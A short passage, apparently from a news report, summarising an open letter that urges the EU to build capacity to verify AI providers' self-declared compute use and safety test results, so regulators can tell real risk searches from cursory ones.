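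They point out in their open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. Without it, a regulator would have trouble distinguishing a company that searched for new risks and found none from one that barely searched.
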